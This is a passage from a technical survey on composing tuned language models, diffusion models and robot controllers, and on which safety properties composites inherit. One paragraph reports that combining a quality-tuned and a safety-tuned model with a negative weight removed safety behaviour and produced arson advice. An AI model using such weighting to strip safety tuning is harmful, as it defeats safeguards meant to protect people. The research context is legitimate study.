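A language model writes a response one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and adding a given token always leads to the same next state, so transitions are deterministic. Developers often tune a model by rewarding complete responses and penalizing it for departing from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of tuning. The reward for response y to prompt x is r(x, y), and the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Here β is the temperature, and the reference model takes the place of the passive dynamics.

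Van Niekerk and colleagues' OR rule is exact here provided that all the tuned models share the same reference model and the same β, and that the reward comes at the end of the response. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) note in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that a reward with no natural division into steps can always be assigned to the last token.

### A formula for whole responses

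The best possible model for reward r_i is

π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r_i(x, y)/β) / Z_i(x)

where Z_i(x) is the average of exp(r_i/β) over responses drawn from the reference model. This is the optimal control of an LMDP written for a whole trajectory instead of a single step, and Z_i(x) is the desirability of the prompt.

Suppose a user writes that a drain is blocked. The reference model assigns probability 1/4 to each of four two-token responses, and β is 1. Acid works but is dangerous, and soap is safe but does not work.

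| Response | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Helpful model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use acid | 4.16 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Use soap | 0 | 4.16 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Get help | 3.53 | 3.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Get lost | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The exponentials of the rewards are 64, 1, 34 and 1 in some order, so Z is 25 for both models.

### Either reward: a mixture of models

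Let the new reward be the soft maximum β log Σ w_i exp(r_i/β). Its optimum is proportional to π_ref Σ w_i exp(r_i/β). The formula above gives π_ref exp(r_i/β) = Z_i π_i, so

π*(y|x) = Σ w_i Z_i(x) π_i(y|x) / Σ w_j Z_j(x)

To sample from this mixture, one picks a model with probability proportional to w_i Z_i(x) and generates the whole response from it. With equal weights, each of the two drain models has a 0.5 probability of being picked, and "Use acid" has a probability of 0.325.

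The tuned models alone do not determine the shares. Adding 1 to every helpfulness reward for this prompt leaves the helpful model unchanged, but multiplies its Z by 2.72 and raises its share to 0.73. Developers usually learn rewards from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, and a constant added to both rewards has no effect on those choices. The shares are therefore partly arbitrary unless someone fixes this constant for each prompt.

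OR is also rarely what a developer wants from these two objectives, since it counts a dangerous answer as a success if it is helpful. Mixing also cannot improve on the best component in a test that marks each response right or wrong. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mixture's expected accuracy is the weighted average of its components' accuracies.

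### A weighted sum of rewards: a product over whole responses

For AND, let the new reward be Σ w_i r_i, with weights that sum to 1. Rearranging the formula for a tuned model gives

r_i/β = log(π_i/π_ref) + log Z_i

Putting this into the optimum for the new reward cancels the reference model. The Z_i do not depend on the response, so they disappear when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The result is a normalized geometric mean:

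π*(y|x) = Π π_i(y|x)^(w_i) / Σ Π π_i(y′|x)^(w_i)

where the sum runs over all responses y′. Unlike the OR rule, this one needs only the tuned models.

With equal weights, the values before rescaling are √(0.64 × 0.01) = 0.08 for both "Use acid" and "Use soap", 0.34 for "Get help" and 0.01 for "Get lost". Dividing by their sum, 0.51, gives "Get help", the most likely response, a probability of 0.67.

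If the weights do not sum to 1, the reference model stays in the product, raised to the power 1 − Σ w_i. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the case of one tuned model with weight λ. The product is then the model that tuning with a KL penalty coefficient of β/λ would have produced, so a developer can try different coefficients without retraining.

### Why multiplying token by token gives a different answer

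A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, so practical methods such as PoEM apply the product rule to each token separately. This is the same as averaging the models' logits, the scores from which they compute next-token probabilities.

The correct probability of the next token has an additional factor. It is proportional to

Π π_i(y_t | x, y_<t)^(w_i) × A(x, y_≤t)

where y_<t is the response so far, y_≤t is the response including the new token, and A is the sum of Π π_i^(w_i) over every way of continuing from there. A is 1 if the models agree about everything that could follow, and smaller if they disagree. Blondel and colleagues derive the general version of this look-ahead from the chain rule of probability, and show that it is a case of the soft Bellman equation: a token's correct score includes the logarithm of a sum over all its continuations. In Hunt and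 colleagues' terms, the missing factor is the future divergence.

In the drain example, both models assign probability 0.65 to starting with "Use" and 0.35 to starting with "Get", so the token-by-token product does too. A is 0.25 after "Use", because the continuations that are likely under one model are unlikely under the other, and 1 after "Get", where the models are identical. Including A lowers the probability of "Use" to 0.31.

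| Response | Mixture (OR) | Product over whole responses (AND) | Product token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use acid | 0.325 | 0.16 | 0.325 |
| Use soap | 0.325 | 0.16 | 0.325 |
| Get help | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Get lost | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Because the example is symmetric, multiplying token by token gives exactly the OR answer, including twice the correct probability for "Use acid". A greedy decoder, which always takes the most likely token, would do worse because it would start with "Use" and could never reach "Get help".

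Chan and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find physicists who were also authors. The token-by-token product gave more probability to "a great guy" and less to "Carl Sagan" than the product over whole responses did. Generic openings such as "a" are likely after both prompts, even when they lead to endings that are not likely after both. Across 200 completions, the whole-response product had a correlation of 0.958 with the probabilities GPT-2 gave when the prompt asked directly for a physicist and author, compared with 0.090 for the token-by-token product.

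Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, extends several partial responses in parallel. It weights each one by how closely the models' predictions have agreed so far, then copies high-weight responses and drops low-weight ones. In the drain example, responses starting with "Use" would end up with a quarter of the weight of those starting with "Get", which restores the right proportions. The method converges to the whole-response product as the number of parallel responses grows.

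Chan and colleagues combined prompts or pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, using ten parallel responses, on tasks such as arithmetic problems and database queries. Multiplying probabilities usually worked better than averaging them, and accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation to the whole-response product was closer. These tests support the look-ahead, but none combined models tuned for different rewards.

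### Combining tuned models as they generate text

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced multi-objective decoding, which applies the token-by-token product to models tuned for different rewards and picks the most likely token. They acknowledge that working at the token level may reduce performance.

Multi-objective decoding combined three copies of Llama-2-7B, tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, it achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than averaging the models' parameters. Retraining on the combined reward gave a better balance between harmlessness and humour, but requires a new training run for every choice of weights.

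A second test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general response quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the product scored 45.1 on coding and 0.58 on toxicity, compared with 41.7 and 5 for the coding model alone. With roughly equal weights, the product's toxicity was almost zero, but its coding score fell to 22.0, lower than that of any of the three models alone.

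Weights can also be negative. Shi and colleagues tuned one copy of Alpaca-7B for better answers and another for safer ones, then combined them with weights of 5 and −4, respectively. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 for the first model alone to −14.88, and the combination gave advice on setting a house on fire. Anyone who can run both models can therefore use the safer one to produce harmful output without training a harmful model.

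The token-level error seems to matter less when one of the two models is the reference. Liu and colleagues report that their combinations behaved very similarly to models retrained with the corresponding charge. Setting λ far above 1 caused problems, however. In one example with a 7-billion-parameter model, a λ of 1 produced a warning against making fake credit cards, while a λ of 10 produced a partly incoherent one.

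### Averaging the models' parameters

Running several models at once takes more memory and computation. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed averaging their parameters into a single model instead. If θ_i are the parameters of the model tuned for reward i, the combined model has parameters Σ w_i θ_i. The models must have the same architecture and start from the same parameters.

If tuning changes only a final linear layer, averaging parameters is the same as averaging logits. In general the two differ, and Shi and colleagues prove that the optimal model for a combined reward may lie outside the set that parameter averaging can reach. Their example uses self-attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. Self-attention multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, so reversing the signs of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the original and reversed models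 equally sets both matrices to zero. Models with the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much, but the example shows that the result of averaging parameters depends on more than the models' behaviour.

The best weights for averaging the models may also differ from the weights on the rewards. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, analyse a simple case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters. If the first reward falls four times as fast as the second and both count equally, the best combination is 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂, but a rewarded soup uses 0.5 of each. Their method, Bone Soup, tunes each component on a mixture of the rewards. In the example above, an equal average of components tuned on 70–30 and 30–70 mixtures is about 0.77θ₁ + 0.23θ₂.

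Another method, MAGE, steers the Bone Soup model with value models. These predict the final reward from a partial response, which provides some of the look-ahead that logits lack. Xie and colleagues tested all these methods on Llama-2-7B. The table gives each method's hypervolume, which is the area of reward combinations that its results match or exceed.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous |
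|---|---|---|
| Retraining for each choice of weights | 5.84 | 8.39 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 6.22 | 8.22 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.05 | 8.54 |
| Bone Soup | 6.87 | 9.46 |
| MAGE (best version) | 7.18 | 10.95 |

Neither of the two older methods was consistently better than the other. Covering only six choices of weights, against 11 for the older methods, probably lowered the retrained models' hypervolume. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models used for scoring matched human preferences in only about 73% and 74% of test cases, respectively. A version of MAGE still did better than rewarded soups when GPT-4 was the judge.

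Another alternative to composition is to train one model on a mixture of data for all the objectives. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For Llama-3-8B, rewarded soups improved the average score by 9.6%, the best data mixture by 10.2% and the paper's own merging method by 15.0%. For Mistral-7B, the changes were −0.2%, 1.5% and 3.4%, respectively.

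For Llama-3-8B, the harmlessness gain came entirely from OR-Bench, a benchmark concerned with refusals. On the safety benchmark SaladBench, the original model scored 91.2 and the model tuned only for harmlessness scored 92.4, but averaging the tuned model with others lost this small gain. The rewarded soup scored 90.9 and the best merged model 89.9.

*AutoMixAlign* (2025) reports a stronger result for data mixing. The method adjusts the mixture of training data during tuning, and the better of its two algorithms had a higher average score than every merged model in all three set-ups.

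### Tuned models are not exact optima

Both composition rules assume that each model is the exact optimum for its reward, which real tuning does not achieve. *LLMdoctor* (2026) uses rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding as baselines, and tunes Alpaca-7B separately for helpfulness and harmlessness by DPO with β = 0.01. Suppose people prefer one response to another 52.5% of the time. Under the standard model of preferences, the two responses' rewards differ by 0.1, and the exact optimum would multiply the reference model's odds between them by exp(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000. Developers usually stop training early, so few models are likely to change the odds that much.

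Any tuned model is the exact optimum for the reward β log(π_i/π_ref). The whole-response product is exact for these implied rewards, even if they differ from what the developer intended. If tuning for harmlessness has accidentally made a dangerous answer more likely, that answer has a positive implied reward, which increases its weight in the product.

Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect tuning. If each tuned model's log-probability for every response is within L of the optimal model's, and the reference model's KL divergence from each tuned and each optimal model is at most C, the whole-response product loses at most 2 exp(C) L. L covers a complete response, so small per-token errors can add up. For example, an error of 0.01 per token in the same direction over 200 tokens makes L equal to 2. With C = 1, the bound is then about 11, more than twice the full range of rewards in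 the drain example. The bound excludes the additional error from multiplying token by token.

Imperfect tuning may also explain part of Bone Soup's advantage. Xie and colleagues found that tuning on a single reward was less stable than tuning on a mixture, with sudden jumps in KL divergence that forced training to stop early. Models extrapolated from Bone Soup's components even scored higher on individual rewards than the models tuned only on those rewards.

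## Combining diffusion and energy-based models

Image generators raise the same composition problem as language models, although they refine a whole picture at once instead of adding one token at a time. An energy-based model assigns each image x an energy E(x) and a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)). A diffusion model is trained on images with added noise. At each noise level, it learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images and points towards more likely ones. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in small steps, following the score and adding a little fresh noise each time. The same methods can generate molecules and robot movements.

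### Mixtures keep their form at every noise level

OR again corresponds to adding densities. Adding noise to a mixture gives the same result as mixing the noised components, so if component k has density p_k at some noise level, the mixture's density there is Σ w_k p_k(x). Its score is

∇log Σ w_k p_k(x) = Σ m_k(x) ∇log p_k(x), with m_k(x) = w_k p_k(x) / Σ w_s p_s(x)

Here m_k(x) is the posterior probability that the noisy sample x came from component k. This is the LMDP mixing rule with densities in place of desirabilities. Densities and desirabilities both satisfy linear equations, and the term σ²∇log p in the diffusion sampler's drift matches the optimal control force, σ²Bᵀ∇log z.

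Adding noise of variance 1 to an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with means −1 and 1 and each with variance 1, raises the variance of each component to 2. At x = 1, the components then have scores of −1 and 0 and posterior probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, so the mixture's score is 0.27 × (−1) + 0.73 × 0 = −0.27.

### Why the scores of a product do not add

AND corresponds to multiplying densities. The product of the same two distributions, rescaled to a proper density, is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Adding noise of variance 1 raises its variance to 1.5, so the correct score is −x/1.5. But the scores of the noised components are −(x + 1)/2 and −(x − 1)/2, which add up to −x, the score of a distribution with variance 1.0. The summed scores pull samples towards 0 1.5 times as strongly as they should. They become correct when the noise reaches zero, but by then the sampler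 has moved the samples too far. Following the summed scores down from a very high noise level gives a final variance of 0.33 instead of 0.5.

Averaging the scores instead of adding them targets the geometric mean √(p₁p₂). In this example the average is exact at every noise level, but in general it is not. The correct noised density is proportional to

√(p₁(x) p₂(x)) × ∫ √(p₁(x₀|x) p₂(x₀|x)) dx₀

where p_k(x₀|x) is component k's probability that x₀ is the clean image behind the noisy image x. The integral corresponds to the look-ahead factor A for language models, and it is smaller where the components disagree about what lies behind the noise. Averaging the scores leaves it out.

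Suppose that component 1 generates −11 with probability 0.65 and 10 with probability 0.35, while component 2 generates −9 and 10 with the same probabilities. Only 10 is possible under both components. But noise with a standard deviation of 3 blurs −11 and −9 together, so each component then places about 65% of its samples on the left. A sampler that averages the scores does roughly the same, and as the noise falls, those samples end up between −11 and −9, where neither component generates anything. The token-by-token product failed in the same way in the drain example, where both language models favoured "Use" for different reasons.

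### Adding energies, then scores

Energy-based models were combined before diffusion models were. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) add the concepts' energies for AND and use the soft minimum −log Σ exp(−E_k) for OR. For NOT, they subtract a small multiple of the unwanted concept's energy from another concept's energy, because negation alone produces chaotic textures. They draw samples by Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image towards lower energy and adds a little noise. This method samples from the combined energy directly, so it avoids the problem with noised products.

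The OR formula assumes that the sum of exp(−E_k) over all images is the same for every component. Adding a constant to one energy function changes that model's share of the mixture, just as adding a constant to a reward does for language models.

In a test on simulated scenes, separate models controlled an object's position and colour. On their own, they were correct in 98% and almost 100% of images. Combining them with AND lowered accuracy to 80% for position and 81% for colour. OR preserved accuracy better. Two models for opposite corners placed the object correctly in 87.5% and 81.7% of images, and combining them with OR placed it in one of those corners in 84.5%, almost exactly the average.

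Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, applied AND and NOT to diffusion models. For concepts c₁, …, c_n, such as short text prompts, their combined score is

s(x) + Σ w_i (s(x|c_i) − s(x))

where s(x|c_i) is the score given concept c_i and s(x) is the score of a model with no prompt. Each difference represents what one concept adds, so the formula counts the general plausibility of an image only once. With weights of 1, the target is correct if the concepts are independent given the image. The sampler, however, is the ordinary one, so it has the error described above.

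They tested the method on CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes with simple objects, where each training label gave the position of only one object. The generated images had objects in all the requested positions 86% of the time for one position, 59% for two and 31% for three. An energy-based model scored 71%, 28% and 7%. If mistakes at different positions were independent, the method would have scored 75% for two positions and 65% for three, so composition itself must have introduced errors. Liu and colleagues also report limited success in combining diffusion models trained on different datasets.

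### Letting samples settle at each noise level

Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, attribute such failures to the sampler rather than the models. The summed scores are exactly the scores of the product of the noised densities, though not those of the noised product. In the Gaussian example, the sequence of products of noised densities has a variance of 1.0 when the noise variance is 1 and ends at the correct variance of 0.5.

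Their remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes random steps designed so that their long-run distribution is the target. At each noise level, the sampler takes several such steps with the summed scores before lowering the noise further. One choice is Langevin dynamics, which becomes exact in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small steps. For larger steps, an accept-or-reject test removes the error from step size. The test compares densities, so the model has to output an energy instead of only a score.

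On two-dimensional products, the average log-likelihood of the samples rose from −6.5 with the ordinary sampler to 2.4 with MCMC. Giving the ordinary sampler as much computation as MCMC raised it only to −2.9. On CLEVR images with five requested positions, the best MCMC method raised the accuracy of an energy-based diffusion model from 51% to 73%. It also raised accuracy from 71% to 92% for a single position, where there is nothing to compose, so much of the gain may come from better sampling in general. MCMC can make generation five times slower, and using energies doubles the memory and computation.

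MCMC would also have difficulty moving the stranded samples in the earlier example to 10, because they would have to cross a wide region where both components have almost no probability.

### Weighting and copying samples

Feynman–Kac correctors, from Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, deal with stranded samples by replacing them. The method moves many samples in parallel with the summed scores, then copies or drops them according to their weights by sequential Monte Carlo, the technique Chan and colleagues used for language models. For the product of two models with scores s₁ and s₂, the logarithm of a sample's weight changes at the rate

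σ² s₁(x) · s₂(x)

apart from a constant shared by all samples. In the Gaussian example, this rate is σ²(x² − 1)/4 when the noise variance is 1. Samples beyond −1 or 1, where both scores point inwards, gain weight relative to those in between. This counteracts the excessive pull and restores the final variance to 0.5.

For the geometric mean, the rate is −(σ²/8)‖s₁ − s₂‖². Samples stuck near −10 lose weight as the noise falls, because one component pulls them towards −11 and the other towards −9. Copies of samples near 10 then replace them.

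If the scores are exact and the time steps are fine enough, the weighted samples converge to the target as their number grows. With a limited number of samples, a few can take almost all the weight. This happened when Skreta and colleagues combined the scores of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with and without a text prompt, and resampling left almost identical images in each batch. Shrinking the weights and resampling during only part of the process restored some variety, but these changes remove the guarantee that the samples converge to the exact target.

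They also generated molecules intended to bind to two proteins at once, for 14 pairs of proteins. They multiplied each molecule's two docking scores, which are computed estimates of binding strength, so a higher product is better. The mean was 64.3 when they averaged the two models' diffusion scores and 69.0 when they added them. Using the weights with the added scores raised the mean only to 69.8, a small change given standard deviations above 20. The weights had a larger effect when the target was the square of the product, raising the mean from 68.1 to 75.5, but the molecules became less diverse.

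### Choosing how the samples move

Different drifts can reach the same target, as long as the weights compensate. *RNE* (2025) gives a way to calculate suitable weights for almost any drift by comparing a noising process with its reversal. This leaves open which drift to use.

Kim, Ahn and Chertkov (2026), in *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion*, answer it by looking for weights that cannot grow out of control. Let the target be a product of densities raised to powers β_k, and let B be the sum of these powers. They vary a number λ that sets how strongly the drift follows the combined score. At λ = 1/B, a term in the weights that grows with the square of the combined score disappears. The remaining terms include

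−(σ²/4B) Σ β_j β_k ‖s_j − s_k‖²

where the sum runs over all pairs of components. If the powers are positive, disagreement can only lower a sample's weight. The other terms are bounded under mild conditions, so no sample's weight can grow arbitrarily fast.

In the Gaussian example, B is 2, and with the usual amount of noise the rule multiplies the summed scores by 3/4. The two scores differ by the same amount everywhere, so all samples keep equal weights and the final variance is exactly 0.5 without any resampling.

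The bound applies at each noise level separately and may become very loose as the noise approaches zero. It also does not guarantee the most accurate samples. In experiments, λ = 1/B worked well for single models and for samplers that add no noise. With several models and a noisy sampler, values between 1/B and 1 were often better.

*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) extends the weights to any smooth function of the component densities, including mixtures and ratios. The method can also favour samples with a high reward r by multiplying the composite density by exp(r/τ), as in the formula for tuned language models. At intermediate noise levels, this requires a prediction of the reward that a noisy sample will have once it is fully denoised. The prediction is a soft value function, which is usually too hard to compute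 exactly, so Mattar and Freedman estimate it by running the sampler to the end. The samples closely matched the exact targets for Gaussian models, and the method also worked on small images of handwritten digits.

### Tracking densities instead of sampling a product

The mixing rule for OR requires the component densities, but a diffusion model supplies only scores. *The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) shows how to update each model's log-density along a sample's path from quantities the sampler already computes. The resulting method is called SuperDiff.

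One test split CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, into two halves of five classes and trained a model on each. Results were scored by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. With a deterministic sampler, the two models scored 14.0 and 13.1 separately, and SuperDiff scored 4.4. Picking one of the models at random for each image scored 4.3. The theory predicts similar scores for these two procedures because both sample from the same mixture. A single model trained on all the data scored 6.0 with the deterministic sampler, worse than SuperDiff, but 3.5 with a noisy sampler, better than SuperDiff's 4.0.

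SuperDiff implements AND by choosing weights for the scores at each step so that a sample's log-density changes by the same amount under every model. This aims for samples that are equally likely under all the models, which is different from sampling from their product. In the Gaussian example, only the point 0 meets this condition, whereas the product has a variance of 0.5. An image can also meet the condition while being unlikely under both models.

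This rule nonetheless worked well for blending concepts, such as a sunflower and a lemon. For 20 pairs of concepts, an automated test used questions about each image to rate how well it showed each concept, and kept the lower rating. SuperDiff averaged 39.9, compared with 32.5 for averaging the score functions and 27.6 for a single prompt describing both concepts.

### When the product is the wrong target

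Better sampling does not help if the product is not what the user wants. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) considers one model of images with a single object in the lower left and another of images with a single object in the upper right. Someone who combines them probably wants both objects in one image. But each model gives such an image a probability of zero, so the product does too. Dividing by the density of an unprompted model, as Liu and colleagues' formula does, cannot make such an image possible.

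Bradley and colleagues instead start from the score of an empty background and add, for each object, the difference between that object's score and the background's. If each component changes only its own region of the image, independently of the rest, the differences don't interfere, so the summed scores are correct at every noise level and the ordinary sampler works without correction. The generated images can contain more objects than any training image.

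In their experiments, this composition worked for several objects but deteriorated as more were added. When the background model instead generated one object in a random place, composition failed completely and often produced no objects. The relevant regions can also be colour channels rather than areas of the image. Yellow objects differed from the grey background mainly in the blue channel. They composed well with blue, cyan and magenta objects, which left that channel almost unchanged, but not with red or green ones.

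*From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly argues against giving each model one fixed weight. A model trained only on shapes makes arbitrary predictions about colours, but a product of models includes those predictions at every position. The paper's method lets each model's influence vary by position and does not try to sample from a product.

*CMAD* (2026) treats combining models as a stochastic optimal control problem. The user chooses a cost for the combined model to minimize, rather than a combined density, so the method learns how to combine the models for the task, whereas the methods above apply a fixed formula.

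### Moving a robot arm

The same operations also apply to robot actions. A diffusion policy generates a robot's next actions from noise, and a diffusion planner generates a whole trajectory. *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) combines the distributions of diffusion-based or flow-based policies at run time. If such a system only adds or averages scores, it can make the errors described above, and a stranded sample would be a movement that suits neither task.

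*Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (Urain, Li and colleagues, 2021) multiplies policies directly, without diffusion. Each policy assigns an energy to every possible acceleration of a robot arm's joints. One policy favours accelerations towards the target. Others give zero probability to accelerations that do not brake hard enough when part of the arm is approaching an obstacle. The controller adds the energies and searches for the most likely acceleration, testing 10,000 candidates in each of two rounds. It can do this at least 500 times a second on a graphics processor.

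Urain and colleagues compared the method with Riemannian motion policies and artificial potential fields, which compute an acceleration for each component separately and then add them. The sum can be poor for every component. For example, a forward and a backward acceleration can cancel and leave the arm stuck, even when moving sideways would have suited both components. The table gives the number of successes in 100 simulated trials in the three hardest environments. "Pose" means that the hand also had to reach a given orientation.

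| Environment and goal | Product of policies | Riemannian motion policies | Potential fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double cross, position | 91 | 84 | 76 |
| First cage, position | 89 | 55 | 43 |
| Second cage, position | 46 | 5 | 4 |
| Double cross, pose | 87 | 63 | 60 |
| First cage, pose | 43 | 18 | 21 |
| Second cage, pose | 14 | 1 | 1 |

The only two collisions were by potential fields in the second cage, so in almost all the failures the arm did not reach the target. The results show that the product gets stuck less often, but not that it is safer, because the other methods hardly ever collided either. All three methods choose one acceleration at a time without planning a route, which probably explains the low success rates in the cages. The product of the best policies for separate objectives also generally differs from the best policy for all of them together, as it did with averaged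 soft Q-functions.

In another test, an arm learned to hit a puck towards a target. Urain and colleagues multiplied the learned policy by fixed policies for approaching the puck and avoiding the table. The arm learned faster and hit the table less often than with two other ways of using the same fixed policies. In one version, the learner could adjust how much influence its own policy had relative to the fixed ones, and the arm became better at hitting the puck but hit the table more often.

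## Which safety properties a composed controller inherits

Suppose engineers measure how often each of several controllers enters a loading bay, then compose the controllers for a new task. If they use exact LMDP composition with non-negative weights, the measurements still apply, because from any given start state the composite enters the bay no more often than the component that enters it most often from that state. The proof uses only the formulas for z and the optimal control.

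### Whole trajectories mix in fixed proportions

The optimal control is u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G[z](x), and the linear Bellman equation gives G[z](x) = exp(q(x)) z(x). Substituting the second formula into the first gives

u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) exp(−q(x)) z(x′) / z(x)

The probability of a whole trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_T, ending at a boundary state x_T, is the product of these factors. Each intermediate value of z appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so only the last and first values remain:

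P(path) = W(path) z(x_T) / z(x₀)

Here W(path) is the trajectory's probability under the passive dynamics times the exponential of minus its total running cost. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) obtains this kind of path distribution for a fixed number of steps by minimizing over whole trajectories at once. A similar cancellation occurs when one conditions a random walk on its final destination. In *The Poisson formula for groups with hyperbolic properties*, this conditioning multiplies the probability of the walk's first steps by a single ratio that depends only on the position reached and the destination.

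W is the same for every component, because the components share their passive dynamics and running costs. Component k therefore has the path distribution P_k(path) = W(path) z_k(x_T) / z_k(x₀). Putting z = Σ w_k z_k into the formula for the composite gives

P(path) = W(path) Σ w_k z_k(x_T) / z(x₀) = Σ m_k(x₀) P_k(path)

where m_k(x₀) = w_k z_k(x₀) / Σ w_s z_s(x₀) is the usual mixture weight, evaluated at the start state. The composite therefore produces the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, as a machine that picks one component at random at the start and follows it to the end.

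The composite controller uses weights m_k(x) that change from state to state. The two descriptions agree because m_k(x) is the probability that the machine picked component k, given that the system has reached x. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to m_k(x₀) times the probability of the path so far under component k, which is W z_k(x)/z_k(x₀). The factor W depends on the earlier path but is the same for every component, and m_k(x₀) is proportional to w_k z_k(x₀), so the product is proportional to w_k z_k(x).

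The same identity holds for soft Q-functions under van Niekerk and colleagues' conditions, and for the mixture of tuned language models.

### Hazards and control effort

Let E be any event that depends on the trajectory, such as entering a hazard at least once. Adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories in E gives

P(E) = Σ m_k(x₀) P_k(E) ≤ max P_k(E)

In the five-cell corridor, starting from cell 1, controller A visits cell 2 with probability 4/21 = 0.19 and controller B visits it with probability 1. The start weights are 0.84 for A and 0.16 for B, so the composite should visit cell 2 with probability 0.84 × 0.19 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.32. This matches the composite's probability of stepping right from cell 1.

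The identity also holds for events further ahead. Controller A reaches cell 3 with probability 0.036 and B with probability 1, which gives a weighted average of 0.19. Calculating the composite's probability from its own step probabilities gives the same answer. The composite's expected totals are weighted averages too. A run from cell 1 takes 1.56 steps on average under A, 3.94 under B and 1.94 under the composite.

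The identity implies an upper bound on control effort. The expected total KL cost of a run equals the KL divergence of the controller's path distribution from the passive one. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of its components' divergences. In cell 1, the KL cost is 0.36 for A and 1.48 for B, a weighted average of 0.54, but only 0.10 for the composite, which is lower than for either component. If the passive dynamics are a default behaviour that engineers trust, the bound means that the composite departs from it no more than the worst component does.

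The averaging rule for events is well known for controllers that actually choose a policy at random at the start. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) uses it to trade safety against cost, because both are weighted averages under such a choice. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it while an agent is still learning. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks either a known safe policy or a newer one, with probabilities that keep the expected constraint cost within its limit. For example, if the safe policy's expected cost is 2, the newer one's could be as high as 12, and the limit is 10, the algorithm must pick the safe policy with probability at least 0.2.

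### Why other ways of mixing can fail

The changing weights are essential. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the system reaches one of two junctions with equal probability. One policy takes a fatal action at the first junction and a safe action at the second, and the other does the reverse. Each policy therefore fails with probability 0.5, but a controller that follows the first policy at the first junction and the second policy at the second junction always fails.

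LMDP weights cannot produce this result. Both policies reach each junction equally often, so arriving at a junction gives no information about which policy the imaginary machine picked. Weights that start at 0.5 therefore stay at 0.5 at both junctions, and the composite fails with probability 0.5.

Heck and colleagues use the example to study shields, which are filters that replace a controller's unsafe actions. They prove that if the permitted failure probability is strictly between 0 and 1, some problems have no shield that always keeps failures within that probability and never interferes with a safe policy. This conflict disappears when the permitted probability is zero. If, in every state, no component takes an action that could lead to failure, then no way of switching between the components can cause one.

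*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to mix policies in ordinary MDPs so that the mixture's rewards and constraint costs are both weighted averages of the individual policies' values. The mixture weights each policy's actions in a state by how often, with discounting, that policy reaches the state and takes them. In an LMDP, the desirability functions provide suitable weights, so there is no need to calculate how often each controller visits each state.

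Some general results about combining AI systems may seem to contradict the path identity. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if it requires something from each. Such joint requirements appeared in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that two agents can each be safe with other partners but unsafe with each other, so no test that examines one agent at a time can identify exactly the safe pairs.

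LMDP composition avoids this problem because every trajectory of the composite is one that a single component could have produced. But this protection applies only within a single run. If controller A sometimes unlocks a gate that stays unlocked after the run, and controller B sometimes walks through unlocked gates, a sequence of runs could lead somewhere that neither controller would reach alone.

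### Which bans survive

Since the bound depends on the worst component, it gives little protection when only one component respects a ban. In the corridor, controller A never uses exit 4, but the composite starting from cell 1 leaves through it with probability 0.16, which is correct behavior for an OR composition.

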